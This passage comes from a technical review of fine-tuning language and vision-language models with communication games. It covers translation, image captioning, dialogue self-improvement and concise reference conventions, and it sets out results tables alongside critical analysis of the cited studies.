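| Weak KL penalty | 55.2% | 0.131 |
| Strong KL penalty | 50.2% | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 0.118 |

The strong KL penalty made the reasoning more predictable but lost more than five points. Tandem training achieved most of that gain and lost 0.7 points, well within the margin of error of about two. When the original model wrote every other step of a solution, the tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of its solo success rate, compared with 94.3% after ordinary RLVR. The differences are small, the model was small, and the reader was an earlier version of the model rather than a person. The results still show that two restraints with similar effects on legibility can reduce performance by very different amounts, which can't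 be predicted from a theorem about the best reward under a given limit.

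## Does fine-tuning through a communication game improve a model at other tasks?

A higher game score is of little use unless the training also improves the model at other tasks, such as translation, image captioning or answering questions about pictures. To test this fairly, researchers have to compare the game-trained model with one that had the same data and the same amount of training but no game. Few experiments so far include this comparison.

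In *Emergent Communication Fine-tuning (EC-FT) for Pretrained Language Models* (2022), Steinert-Threlkeld, Zhou and colleagues proposed a communication game as a last stage of training. Like the researchers behind the first deep-learning experiments, they argued that text alone doesn't teach a model to use language. *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*, by the same four researchers, defines the approach broadly enough to include captioning and summarising as well as reference games. One model writes in a natural language, and a second model has to use that text for some task. Other researchers use games to prepare models for interacting with people. For example, *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) uses repeated conversations, and *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) uses rewards based on where a listener would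 look.

### Translation without translated sentences

Most language pairs have few translated sentences to train on. The standard remedy is back-translation, which Levy and colleagues also used to turn emergent messages into English. Back-translation works only if the model can already translate a little.

The four researchers hoped a game could provide a better starting point. They used mBART, a model that learned 25 languages by repairing damaged text. In the game, its decoder, which writes text, was the speaker, and its encoder, which reads text, was the listener and had to pick out the described photograph from 16. The speaker described each photograph in English or the other language, chosen at random. If sentences in both languages have to identify the same photographs, the model should learn to represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, which would help it translate.

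The speaker learned through straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, and the loss was

L = −log [ exp(1/d₀) / Σᵢ exp(1/dᵢ) ] + (λ/K) Σₖ KL(Sₖ ‖ Qₖ).

dᵢ is the squared distance between the listener's vector for the message and the vector for photograph i, and d₀ is its value for the target. The first term is small when the message is much closer to the target than to the other photographs. The second term limits drift. Sₖ is the speaker's distribution over the k-th of K tokens, and Qₖ is that of a separate language model that does not receive the photograph, so the penalty protects fluency but not accuracy.

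In the game's image variant, the speaker described a photograph. In the text variant, it received an English caption of the photograph and either paraphrased or translated it. Before the game, in both variants, the speaker learned to write English captions and the listener learned to match captions with photographs. All the models, including the baseline, had the same total amount of back-translation. The table shows BLEU averaged over the two directions of translation. The paper's main results give the best of three runs for each method, while the last two columns average the individual runs in its appendix.

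| Language paired with English | Baseline, best run | Image variant, best run | Text variant, best run | Baseline, average | Text variant, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 14.90 | 15.30 | 15.58 | 14.69 | 10.37 |
| German | 22.39 | 21.93 | 22.42 | 22.32 | 22.14 |
| Nepali | 3.60 | 3.43 | 4.14 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Sinhala | 2.95 | 0.04 | 3.02 | 2.88 | 1.95 |

The text variant's best run beat the baseline's in all four languages, by 15% for Nepali and by 0.1% to 5% for the others. The 15% gain is about half a BLEU point, and a score of 4 is far too low for usable translation. The text variant's average score was worse than the baseline's in all four languages. The difference was only 0.2 points for German but larger for the other three, because 4 of the text variant's 12 runs collapsed to a BLEU of 0.1 or less: one for Chinese, one for Sinhala and two of the three for Nepali. The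 baseline never collapsed.

A collapsed run is easy to recognise, so a developer with a few translated sentences could discard it and keep the rest. Among the runs that did not collapse, the text variant scored about 0.8 points above the average baseline for Chinese and 0.7 points above it for Nepali, though only one Nepali run remained. It was no better than the baseline for German or Sinhala. The gains may not come from the game, because the baseline had no captions or photographs and the researchers did not test a model with the caption training but without the game.

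The image variant failed in all three Sinhala runs. The researchers suggest that this happened because the speaker learned to write from image vectors, while translation requires it to write from the encoder's text vectors. The variants also differed in other ways, such as a learning rate six times higher during the image game. With a different image encoder, one of three Sinhala runs reached 2.82, close to the baseline.

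### Captions that identify a photograph

A captioner trained to copy human-written captions also copies their flaws. Conceptual Captions, a set of about three million web photographs, uses the text that web pages attach to their images. This text is often uninformative without the rest of the page. One caption reads "digital art selected for the #", and a captioner trained on the set reproduced it exactly.

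*Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2023) used a reference game to make image captions more informative. The speaker was ClipCap, a captioner built on the language model GPT-2, and the listener was the text-image matching model CLIP, whose weights were fixed. The game used no human captions, and the speaker learned through REINFORCE, with the log-probability that CLIP assigned to the right photograph among 100 as its reward.

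The captioner became much better at the game. On Conceptual Captions, CLIP found the right photograph from its captions 94.4% of the time, compared with 82.5% before the game and 81.6% with the human captions. The more useful test is how closely its captions match those people write. The table gives CIDEr scores, which measure this overlap and give more weight to distinctive phrases.

| Captioner originally trained on | Tested on | Before the game | After the game |
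|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | Conceptual Captions | 87.2 | 55.3 |
| Conceptual Captions | COCO | 37.0 | 53.2 |
| Conceptual Captions | Flickr | 27.6 | 36.4 |
| COCO | COCO | 108.6 | 105.4 |
| COCO | Conceptual Captions | 23.7 | 28.0 |
| COCO | Flickr | 41.7 | 44.8 |

The game made the model's captions less like those it had learned from and more like those in other collections. COCO and Flickr captions, which people wrote to describe the pictures, are plainer than web text. After the game, the adjectives most typical of the Conceptual Captions model were mainly colours, such as "red" and "green", while those most typical of the human captions included "new", "other" and "musical". The game therefore seems to have removed a style rather than taught the model to recognise more in a photograph. It also replaced only part of what human examples provide, since the model's score of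 53.2 on COCO is about half that of the captioner trained on COCO.

Dessì and colleagues repeated the experiment with BLIP, a captioner that does not use CLIP to process images. Its scores on unfamiliar collections mostly rose too, though by less. They also tried rewarding the captioner for how well each caption matched its own photograph, with no other photographs as distractors, and this worked less well. The distractors evidently helped, as they should if the problem was vague captions that suit many pictures.

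People then tried to find the right photograph among ten similar ones. They succeeded 36.2% of the time with the original captioner's text, 42.8% with the human captions and 47.6% with the game-trained captioner's text. With 500 rounds for each kind of caption, the gain over the original captioner is clear. The lead over the human captions is only about one and a half standard errors, and those captions were web text rather than careful descriptions.

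### More candidates, better language

The listener in that experiment was fixed. *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities* (Dutta and Dukkipati, 2025) trained both players and made the game much harder by using 1,250 candidates. The listener used Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, to read the captions.

They trained the speaker with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of REINFORCE that is now common for language models. The speaker writes several captions for the same photograph, here five, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. If the five rewards are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the first caption becomes more probable, the last becomes less probable, and the other three stay as they are. A caption thus has to beat the model's other attempts at the same photograph, so an easy photograph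 doesn't make every caption look good. (The formula that Dutta and Dukkipati print subtracts the sum of the rewards within one caption. Taken literally, it would make successful captions less probable, so it is probably a misprint.)

The gains for a capable model were small. Qwen-VL, a pre-trained model that accepts images and text, went from 82.2 to 83.0 on CIDEr and from 27.8 to 29.0 on BLEU-4, the usual version of BLEU for captions. The abstract reports a rise in BLEU from 44 to 46, but neither number appears in the paper's results. Dutta and Dukkipati trained with three random seeds but do not give the variation between them, so it is hard to tell whether the 0.8-point gain in CIDEr is more than noise.

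The paper also reports a smaller speaker, built from an image encoder and GPT-2. It scored 62.4 on CIDEr, against at most 28.7 for earlier systems that learned without paired images and captions. The paper calls the speaker's training unsupervised, and its title describes improvement "without Additional Data", but unlike those systems, the speaker was first trained on Flickr8k, which has 8,000 photographs with human captions. The paper gives no score for the speaker after that first stage, so we can't tell how much the game added. The title fits Qwen-VL better, because its game used only images.

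The most informative results come from changing the game for the small speaker.

| Candidates | Listener's language model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | Phi-2 | 31.2 |
| 400 | Phi-2 | 23.9 |
| 150 | Phi-2 | 15.0 |
| 50 | Phi-2 | 9.1 |
| 15 | Phi-2 | 3.4 |
| 1,250 | GPT-2 medium | 0.6 |

With 15 candidates, the speaker learned to mention only colours, which was usually enough to win. Players trained from scratch also mention only what they need to when a few features distinguish the target. With more candidates, the speaker has to include more in the caption, but the caption need not be English. With the weaker listener, the captions were gibberish, yet the target was among the listener's top ten choices in 80% of games.

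### Captions that answer questions

A listener that has to pick out a photograph needs only enough detail to exclude the others. *CapRL* (2025) instead has the listener answer multiple-choice questions about a picture. The listener is a language model that can't process images, so it relies on a caption written by another model. If a question is about the colour of a frisbee, the caption has to mention that colour. The reward is the share of questions the listener gets right.

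In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) extended this to video and tested it on more than 20 benchmarks. They trained with GRPO, shuffled the answer options so that the listener couldn't favour a position, and filtered out questions that the listener might answer without the caption. Because a longer caption is more likely to contain the answers, they also added a length bonus, which stays at its maximum up to 2,048 tokens and falls to zero at 3,072. For video, a further reward for correctly ordered timestamps prevents the format from drifting.

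Yang and colleagues report that their small models describe images about as well as much larger ones, such as Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion weights, and sometimes better. But the test closely resembles the training, since both have a language model answer questions from captions. They also report that models pre-trained on captions from the new captioner improved at several other tasks, including understanding space and time, which is more independent evidence of a benefit.

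The method needs no human captions, but large models, including Qwen3-VL with 235 billion weights and Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the questions and correct answers. Some of the small models' improvement may therefore come from the larger models' knowledge, passed on through the questions. The listener turns that knowledge into a reward that is hard to cheat. When a model judges captions directly instead, the captioner learns to exploit the judge's preference for long or short texts.

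### Learning from dialogues that succeed

In *Vision-Language Model Dialog Games for Self-Improvement*, Konyushkova, Kaplanis and colleagues (2025) had two copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, play a game with four photographs. The speaker saw only the target, and the listener saw all four. The listener asked up to three questions, which the speaker answered, and then chose a photograph. The researchers kept the dialogue as training data only if the choice was correct, and they used no reward gradient.

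A lucky guess would pass this filter, so the researchers also gave each finished dialogue to the listener again with the target in each possible position, and kept the dialogue only if the listener was right every time. A listener guessing at random would pass this test one time in 4 with two photographs and one time in 256 with four. The researchers then trained the model on the remaining dialogues with ordinary supervised learning.

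After 1,000 games with photographs from the OpenImages collection, the model's accuracy on yes/no questions about unrelated photographs rose from 73.0% to 83.4%, while its accuracy on counting questions stayed at 56%. With photographs from DOCCI, a collection whose descriptions often include numbers of things, accuracy rose by 6.8 points on yes/no questions and 2.3 points on counting questions.

| Photographs per game | Games that passed the filter | Question-answer pairs | Yes/no accuracy after training |
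|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.7% | 879 | 81.3% |
| 4 | 18.4% | 275 | 83.4% |
| 8 | 0.24% | 34 | 77.1% |

The 0.24% is probably a misprint for 2.4%. Two or three successful games with at most three questions each could not have produced 34 pairs, while 24 games could.

Konyushkova and colleagues conclude that a game should be hard enough to produce informative questions but easy enough to produce many of them. In the last row, accuracy rose by 4.1 points after training on 34 questions and answers, which can't have taught the model much about the visual world. Training may instead have changed how the model answers, for example by making it less inclined to say yes. Separate scores for questions whose answer is yes and questions whose answer is no would show whether this happened.

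The researchers compared the game with training that didn't involve one only for robots, not for general photographs. The robot images came from videos of two arms doing ten tasks, such as opening a drawer, and the test was whether the model could tell from the last frame that the arms had succeeded. In one of the alternatives to the game, called Self-QA, the model asked itself questions about single images and answered them.

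| Training | Correct judgements of success |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| Images with descriptions of the task | 65.0% |
| Self-QA | 67.0% |
| Game, only the speaker's answers | 68% |
| Game, one round | 69.5% |
| Game, second round with new dialogues | 73.0% |

Self-QA achieved most of the improvement without the game, gaining 10.5 points compared with 13 for one round of the game. If the test used all 200 videos, the two methods differ by only five videos, which could easily be chance.

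The game did change the questions, though. A model looking at one image tends to ask about what is there. The paper gives nine example questions from Self-QA, such as whether the image contains a red ball, and the answer to eight of them is yes. In the game, the listener had to tell apart two moments from the same task, so it asked whether the drawer was open or the banana was in the drying rack, and the answers were more mixed. The final test also depends on questions like these. The game also improved the players enough for a second round. The model trained only on the speaker's answers judged success almost as well as the model that also learned from the listener's questions, but it won 17.9% of games, compared with 40.2%.

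Models can also learn from unlabelled images without a communication game. In *VisPlay*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) had one copy of a model write hard questions about an image and another copy answer them. Both copies had the same information, and the model still improved on eight benchmarks.

### A game with no pictures

Captions are short and describe visible things, so games with photographs give a model little practice with abstract ideas or complex sentences. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* therefore describes a text-only reference game, intended to model how children learn from being understood. The speaker reads a passage and writes a summary. The listener, a fixed question-answering model, answers a question about the passage from the summary alone. The reward measures the overlap between the listener's answer and the correct one.

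The researchers first checked whether this reward could teach grammar. They gave the listener passages with words deleted or out of order, and its answers got worse as the damage increased. A learner would therefore get less reward for broken sentences. But removing all the most common words, such as "the" and "of", made the answers only slightly worse, so the incentive to include them was weak.

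A small speaker trained from scratch on 70 million tokens of text failed to improve its reward in any of four runs, and its output turned into nonsense. Starting from a fully pre-trained model of the same size worked better, and the reward rose. The summaries also grew from about half the length of the passage to over 70% of it, since the safest way to answer an unknown question is to leave nothing out. To discourage this, the researchers subtracted a penalty:

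score = (1 − λ) × reward − λ × (length of summary / length of passage).

With a large λ, the speaker dropped function words, as the check had suggested it would. Penalising improbable text instead of long text largely prevented this, because a string of bare nouns is improbable.

No version improved the speaker's grammar on either of two tests. This is weak evidence against a benefit to other tasks, because training lasted only 240 steps and the model scored close to chance on one test even before the game. Still, the game rewarded conveying facts, and a model can get better at that without improving its grammar.

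### Copying the winners or following the reward

Keeping only successful dialogues and training on a reward may look like different methods, but they begin in the same way. If a speaker sends message m with probability π(m) and wins with it a fraction R(m) of the time, the share of m among its successful messages is

π′(m) = π(m) R(m) / Σ π(m) R(m).

Copying these messages makes the frequent winners more probable, as a REINFORCE update without a baseline does. The two methods differ in how far the process goes. For the speaker that calls the red circle "red circle" 90% of the time and "red red" 10% of the time, with success rates of 90% and 95%, one round of filtering raises "red red" to 10.5% of the data. If the listener never changes and the speaker copies each set of winners exactly, "red red" would take 41 rounds to become as common as "red circle". Training on the reward until it stops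 rising would eventually make the speaker say almost only "red red". Konyushkova and colleagues ran one or two rounds, which may be why they saw no private vocabulary, though they warn that one could develop.

*Playpen* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods directly by training Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on seven dialogue games and testing whether the skill carried over to eight others. The training games included a reference game, the word-guessing game Wordle, and Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain others. The supervised version was trained to imitate successful games played by many other models. The direct preference optimisation (DPO) version learned from pairs of games that started the same way, one won and one lost. The GRPO version played its own games, eight attempts at each, and learned from the scores. The game score is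 the share of games the model played within the rules, multiplied by how well it played them.

| Training | Games seen in training | New games | General knowledge and reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 41.9 | 76.9 |
| Supervised | 40.1 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 67.3 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 32.3 | 19.5 | 26.6 | 68.4 |
| GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 | 76.7 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 24.3 | 31.8 | 42.8 | 75.8 |

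Copying doubled the score on familiar games and damaged almost everything else in the table. GRPO gained much less on the familiar games but improved on new ones and did no harm elsewhere. Its scores for knowledge and instructions moved by less than half a point, which is better described as no change than as the balanced improvement Horst and colleagues report. The share of new games that the model played by the rules rose from 54.5% to 67.4%, which accounts for over half of the gain on those games. The model may mainly have learned to follow the format of a game.

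The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training signal, because the supervised model copied other models while the GRPO model learned from its own play. Supervised training on only Llama's own successful games, using a filter like that of Konyushkova and colleagues, would separate the two effects. They also guarded against forgetting by stopping training as soon as the model became worse at predicting unrelated text about images. However, they tested only visual questions, so their model may have lost other skills.

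Supervised training also harmed a larger model, a version of Llama with 70 billion weights. Its score on new games rose from 47.4 to 54.4, but its score on general knowledge and reasoning fell from 60.6 to 44.9. Horst and colleagues did not have the resources to run GRPO at that size, so they could not check whether its advantage holds for a larger model.

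## Does game training make a model easier for people to understand?

When two people refer to the same things repeatedly, their descriptions get shorter and they misunderstand each other less often. Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, give the example of a patient who first asks a nurse for a medicine by its purpose, size and colour, and a week later just asks for "back meds". The short phrase is an ad hoc convention that works because of what the two have already said to each other. It may therefore be specific to one pair, unlike the conventions that spread through populations of from-scratch agents.

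Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s with repeated reference games, in which the same few pictures are targets several times and the listener learns after each choice whether it was right. The pictures are often tangrams, abstract figures that have no agreed names. In an experiment from *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of people shortened their messages from 20 words to 6 over five rounds. In a different experiment, cited in *TRACE* (2026), pairs raised their accuracy from 78% to 96% over six rounds. Practice alone doesn't explain the improvement, since *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) reports that the listeners in 151 pairs sped up most on the tangrams that kept coming back.

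### Models without special training

Hua and Artzi tested five multimodal models, which process images as well as text, as speakers in a game with four similar photographs. Each photograph was the target six times. When the prompt contained only the rules of the game, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages as the game went on, while the two open models mostly repeated their first message for each photograph. When prompted to keep shortening their messages, the three stronger models did so but kept switching to new words, so the listener had to work out a new description each time. They came close to the human pattern only when they were also prompted to reuse words from their earlier messages. Hua and Artzi suggest that models have no reason to be brief because producing words takes them no effort, which is also why from-scratch players send long messages.

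Newer models play better but are no more likely to be brief. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, found that in a tangram game, descriptions by pairs of GPT-5 agents stayed at about 90% of their initial length, while those by pairs of people fell to about 30%. People settled on labels like "the batman", while the models kept listing shapes and colours.

*Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, June 2026) compared two prompts for pairs of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 agents that had to match photographs of baskets over five rounds. One prompt asked the models to be informative but concise, and GPT-5.5 still used about 710 words per round. The other told them to use as few words as possible. It cut the words by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 still placed 97.5% of the baskets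 correctly in the last round. The prompts also differed in other ways, such as the output format, so the instruction to be brief may not account for the whole effect. Both players were copies of the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would have understood the short descriptions.

### Rewarding the shortest description that works

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Saujas Vaduguru and colleagues trained a model to communicate briefly, instead of prompting it to, and then tested it with people. They started from Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, and generated training data from simulated games. Each game had four images and 20 trials, and each image was the target five times.

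1. The speaker received the images, the record of earlier trials and the target, and wrote four alternative descriptions.
2. A listener, also built on Gemma-3-12B, guessed the target from each description separately.
3. The program picked one of the four descriptions at random and added it, with the listener's guess, to the record that both players would see in the next trial.

The program then made preference pairs by matching the shortest successful description from each trial, which was the preferred one, with every description from that trial that was longer or had failed. The researchers trained the speaker on these pairs with a close relative of DPO, which makes the preferred description more probable than the other while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. They used 500 games for photographs and 400 for tangrams.

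Suppose the speaker writes descriptions of 12, 8, 5 and 2 words, and the listener fails only on the two-word one. The five-word description is then preferred to each of the other three. These pairs all come from the same trial, so the rule never directly rewards descriptions for getting shorter over time. It can still make them shorter, because the shortest description that works changes during the game. Two words may fail in the first round and succeed in the fourth, when the listener can look back at a longer description that contains them.

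Vaduguru and colleagues also tried each half of the rule alone. Under a reward for success alone, each of the three successful descriptions ranks above the two-word one, but a short success never ranks above a long one. Because very short descriptions fail more often, this reward tends to favour length, and the speaker trained this way used 7% more words by the end of a game than at the start. Under a reward for brevity alone, the two-word description ranks first, although nobody could use it to find the target. With GPT-5-mini as the listener, this speaker's accuracy on photographs fell almost to chance, which is 25% with four images. No human listener played with this speaker.

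The researchers tested the full method with people, using images that the models had not seen in training. Each listener played one game with the trained speaker and one with a comparison speaker, which was either trained on success alone or not trained for brevity. The researchers recruited 65 people for the photograph games, 60 for the tangram games, and another 105 for games in which a person was the speaker.

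| | Photographs | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|
| Change in message length over a game | −41% | −29% |
| Change in success over a game | +15% or 16% | +27% |
| Gain in listeners' speed by the fourth repetition | 52% | 35% |
| Complete games with the trained speaker | 63 | 60 |
| Complete games between two people | 30 | 12 |

The paper gives the gain in success on photographs as 15% in its abstract and 16% in its introduction. By the last repetition, listeners responded faster to this speaker than to any of the comparison speakers, so growing familiarity with the images can't fully explain their faster responses.

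This is the best evidence so far that game training can make a model easier for people to follow, but the benefit is mainly that listeners need less effort. The speaker trained on success alone was more accurate but wrote much longer messages. Response times included the time spent reading the description, so part of the gain in speed comes from having less text to read. When asked which speaker was easier to understand, listeners showed no clear preference on photographs, but on tangrams they preferred the speaker trained for brevity to the one without that training.

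It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from conventions rather than better-chosen words. The trained speaker did reuse its earlier words, as people do. A stronger test would show the last round's descriptions to people who had not played the earlier rounds. If they did just as well, the descriptions would be concise but would not depend on a shared history.

The result contrasts with the tests of 2020, in which people found a captioner harder to understand after the game had changed its weights. One likely reason is that Vaduguru and colleagues kept the listener fixed while the speaker trained. The researchers say their method needs no additional human data. This is true of the games, but they prepared the listener and the tangram speaker's vision network with human captions or descriptions. None of this text came from repeated games, so the models couldn't learn from it how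 people shorten a description.

### Television scripts

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained models on human examples instead of a game. In the script of a television comedy, for example, a character first mentions "the Seattle Christmas parade" and later just "the parade". A program found such chains of references in 2,000 scripts and turned them into preference pairs. In about 11,000 pairs, the preferred text uses the short phrase when the thing comes up again. In another 10,000 or so, it uses the full phrase at the first mention, so that the model doesn't learn to be brief with someone who can't yet know what the short phrase means. The models also learned to write a special marker before each repeated mention.

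The test was a game with words instead of pictures. The speaker had to describe one of four household objects, such as a dustpan, without using its name, and each object was the target six times. The trained Gemma-2-9B shortened its messages by 26%, from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, and the trained Llama-3.1-8B by 14%. As their messages got shorter, their accuracy rose, ending close to that of the original models, whose messages did not get shorter. In one game, the trained Gemma eventually called a bowl "the round thing", although the other objects included plates. Its partner understood this, but it would probably confuse a newcomer.

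The effect of the training carried over to a second task, answering questions about public services from a document. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the trained Gemma's references more concise than the original's in 121 cases and less concise in 45, with most of the rest tied. Both models' scores on a general test of ability changed by less than a point. Neither the training text nor the training method involved a game, so these results suggest that the tendency to shorten references can transfer between quite different settings.

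But no person listened to the trained models. The listener was GPT-4o-mini, and the 200 people in the main human study were speakers whose messages were compared with the models' messages. The researchers excluded 35.5% of these people because they kept changing their descriptions, perhaps after misreading the instructions. The remaining speakers shortened their messages to 17.3 characters, well below either model. In Vaduguru and colleagues' games between people, 9 of 30 speakers on photographs and 6 of 12 on tangrams also never settled on stable descriptions. Settling on stable descriptions is therefore common but far from universal among people, and a model that matches the selected speakers is more consistent than many people are.

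### Where the listener looks

In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Téa Wright and Alane Suhr (2026) used eye movements to get a training signal for each word of a description, instead of one for the whole description. They first trained a version of the multimodal model Molmo on recordings of people's eye movements as they listened to a description of an object and looked for it in a photograph. Given a photograph and a description, the model estimates where a person would be looking after each word. On new recordings, its estimate after the last word fell inside the box around the object 84.4% of the time.

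A second copy of Molmo, the speaker, then learned to describe objects through REINFORCE, with rewards based on the estimated gaze. In one version, every word of a description earned a reward if the gaze entered the box at any point. In another, each word earned a reward for how much closer it brought the gaze:

rₜ = [d(gₜ₋₁, b) − d(gₜ, b)] / d(g₀, b),

where gₜ is the point of gaze after word t, b is the box and d is the distance between them. If the gaze starts 200 pixels from the box, "man" brings it within 80 pixels and "pink" takes it inside, the two words earn 0.6 and 0.4. Later words earn nothing while the gaze stays there, so the speaker gains little by adding them. A KL penalty kept the speaker close to the original Molmo. Without it, descriptions collapsed to one or two tokens.

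About 600 people then heard a computer voice read descriptions and clicked on the object they thought each description meant. The table includes a speaker trained only on whether an ordinary listener model found the object.

| Speaker | Correct | Words | Seconds to find the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Molmo | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Gaze, reward for reaching the box | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
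| Gaze, reward for getting closer | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Success only, no gaze | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| People | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The abstract reports that descriptions shrank from 15.4 to 4.0 words and success rose to 80.0%, but different speakers achieved these gains. The speaker that used four words was no more accurate than the original, and the one that reached 80.0% used 9.5 words. As in the games of Vaduguru and colleagues, rewarding success alone produced the most accurate speaker, but its descriptions were wordy. People also saw each object only once, so this experiment tests how well a stranger understands a description and provides no evidence about conventions.

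Simpler methods may work as well as gaze rewards. With a machine listener, a small penalty per token shortened the success-only speaker's descriptions from 19.7 to 9.5 words and lowered accuracy by less than a point, to 61.1%. The best gaze-trained speaker in that test used 5.2 words but reached only 54.2%. Training directly on about 90 human-written descriptions gave 60.3% with 3.3 words, though two of the four test sets contained descriptions of the same kind. Wright and Suhr did not test either alternative with people. The gaze rewards also transferred poorly to other models. With the same settings, the reward for getting closer lowered the accuracy of LLaVA, another open model, from 28.3% to 20.5%, which the researchers attribute to a lack of tuning for that model.

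### Can a model stand in for a human listener?

All these methods use a model as the listener in training, testing or both, because people are slow and expensive. Some evidence supports this substitution. When Hua and Artzi had models listen to recorded messages from human speakers, GPT-4 reached 100% accuracy by the end of the game, compared with 99.5% for people. But in that version each photograph kept the same letter throughout, so a model could succeed by linking repeated phrases to letters without looking at the photographs. When the letters changed every time, GPT-4 finished at about 91%. Vaduguru and colleagues guarded against this shortcut by showing their training listener the images a second time in a new order. In a pilot study by Hua and colleagues, people who spoke to GPT-4o-mini and people who spoke to other people produced similar messages and were about equally successful.

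These checks used messages written by people. The evidence is worse for the more important case, in which the listener hears messages from another model. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, pairs of models and mixed pairs of a person and a model began at about the same accuracy, 56% and 54%. The model pairs reached 99% by the fourth round, while the mixed pairs improved slowly and remained behind pairs of people. Testing only model pairs would have made the models' communication look almost perfect.

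Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests why. The researchers tested whether the agents' shared vocabulary came from their conversations by comparing real pairs with artificial ones, which they made by matching rounds from different games in which players described the same shape at a similar stage. Among people, real partners were much more likely to share wording than artificial ones. Among the GPT-5 agents, an average of 97.9% of turns contained shared wording in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial ones. Two copies of a model tend to use the same wording even before they exchange messages, so one may understand the other's description because it would have written something similar. Vaduguru and colleagues also built their speaker and training listener on the same model, which makes their test with people especially necessary.

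Tests with a model listener can also score a speaker too low or rank speakers wrongly. In Wright and Suhr's experiment, a model listener found the object from 45.7% of the original Molmo's descriptions, while people found it from 75.2%. Part of this gap comes from the model's stricter task, which was to draw a box around the object instead of clicking on it. The ranking of speakers also differed. With the model listener, the highest score for accuracy and brevity combined went to a speaker rewarded only for the words up to the moment the estimated gaze first entered the box. People found the object from 73.3% of that speaker's descriptions, slightly less than for the original. Another speaker, trained with an ordinary listener model, put extra spaces into more than half of its descriptions. Some of these spaces split words and garbled the speech that people heard, which a listener reading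 text could miss.

In ordinary conversation, the listener can also reply. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, let both partners write freely as they matched 12 baskets over four rounds, with people and GPT-5.2 paired in every combination of speaker and listener. Pairs of people improved by about 4 percentage points per round, from 80% to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 points per round. The model sometimes began describing the baskets in the wrong order. It also kept adding new details to descriptions that had already worked, and some people who asked for clarification eventually gave up. When GPT-5.2 played both roles, accuracy fell by only about 5 points per round, so testing with a model listener again missed much of the problem.

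GPT-5.2 had no training for this game, so its failure does not show that the trained speakers would fail too. They have not been tested in the same way, because their listeners could choose an object but not reply.
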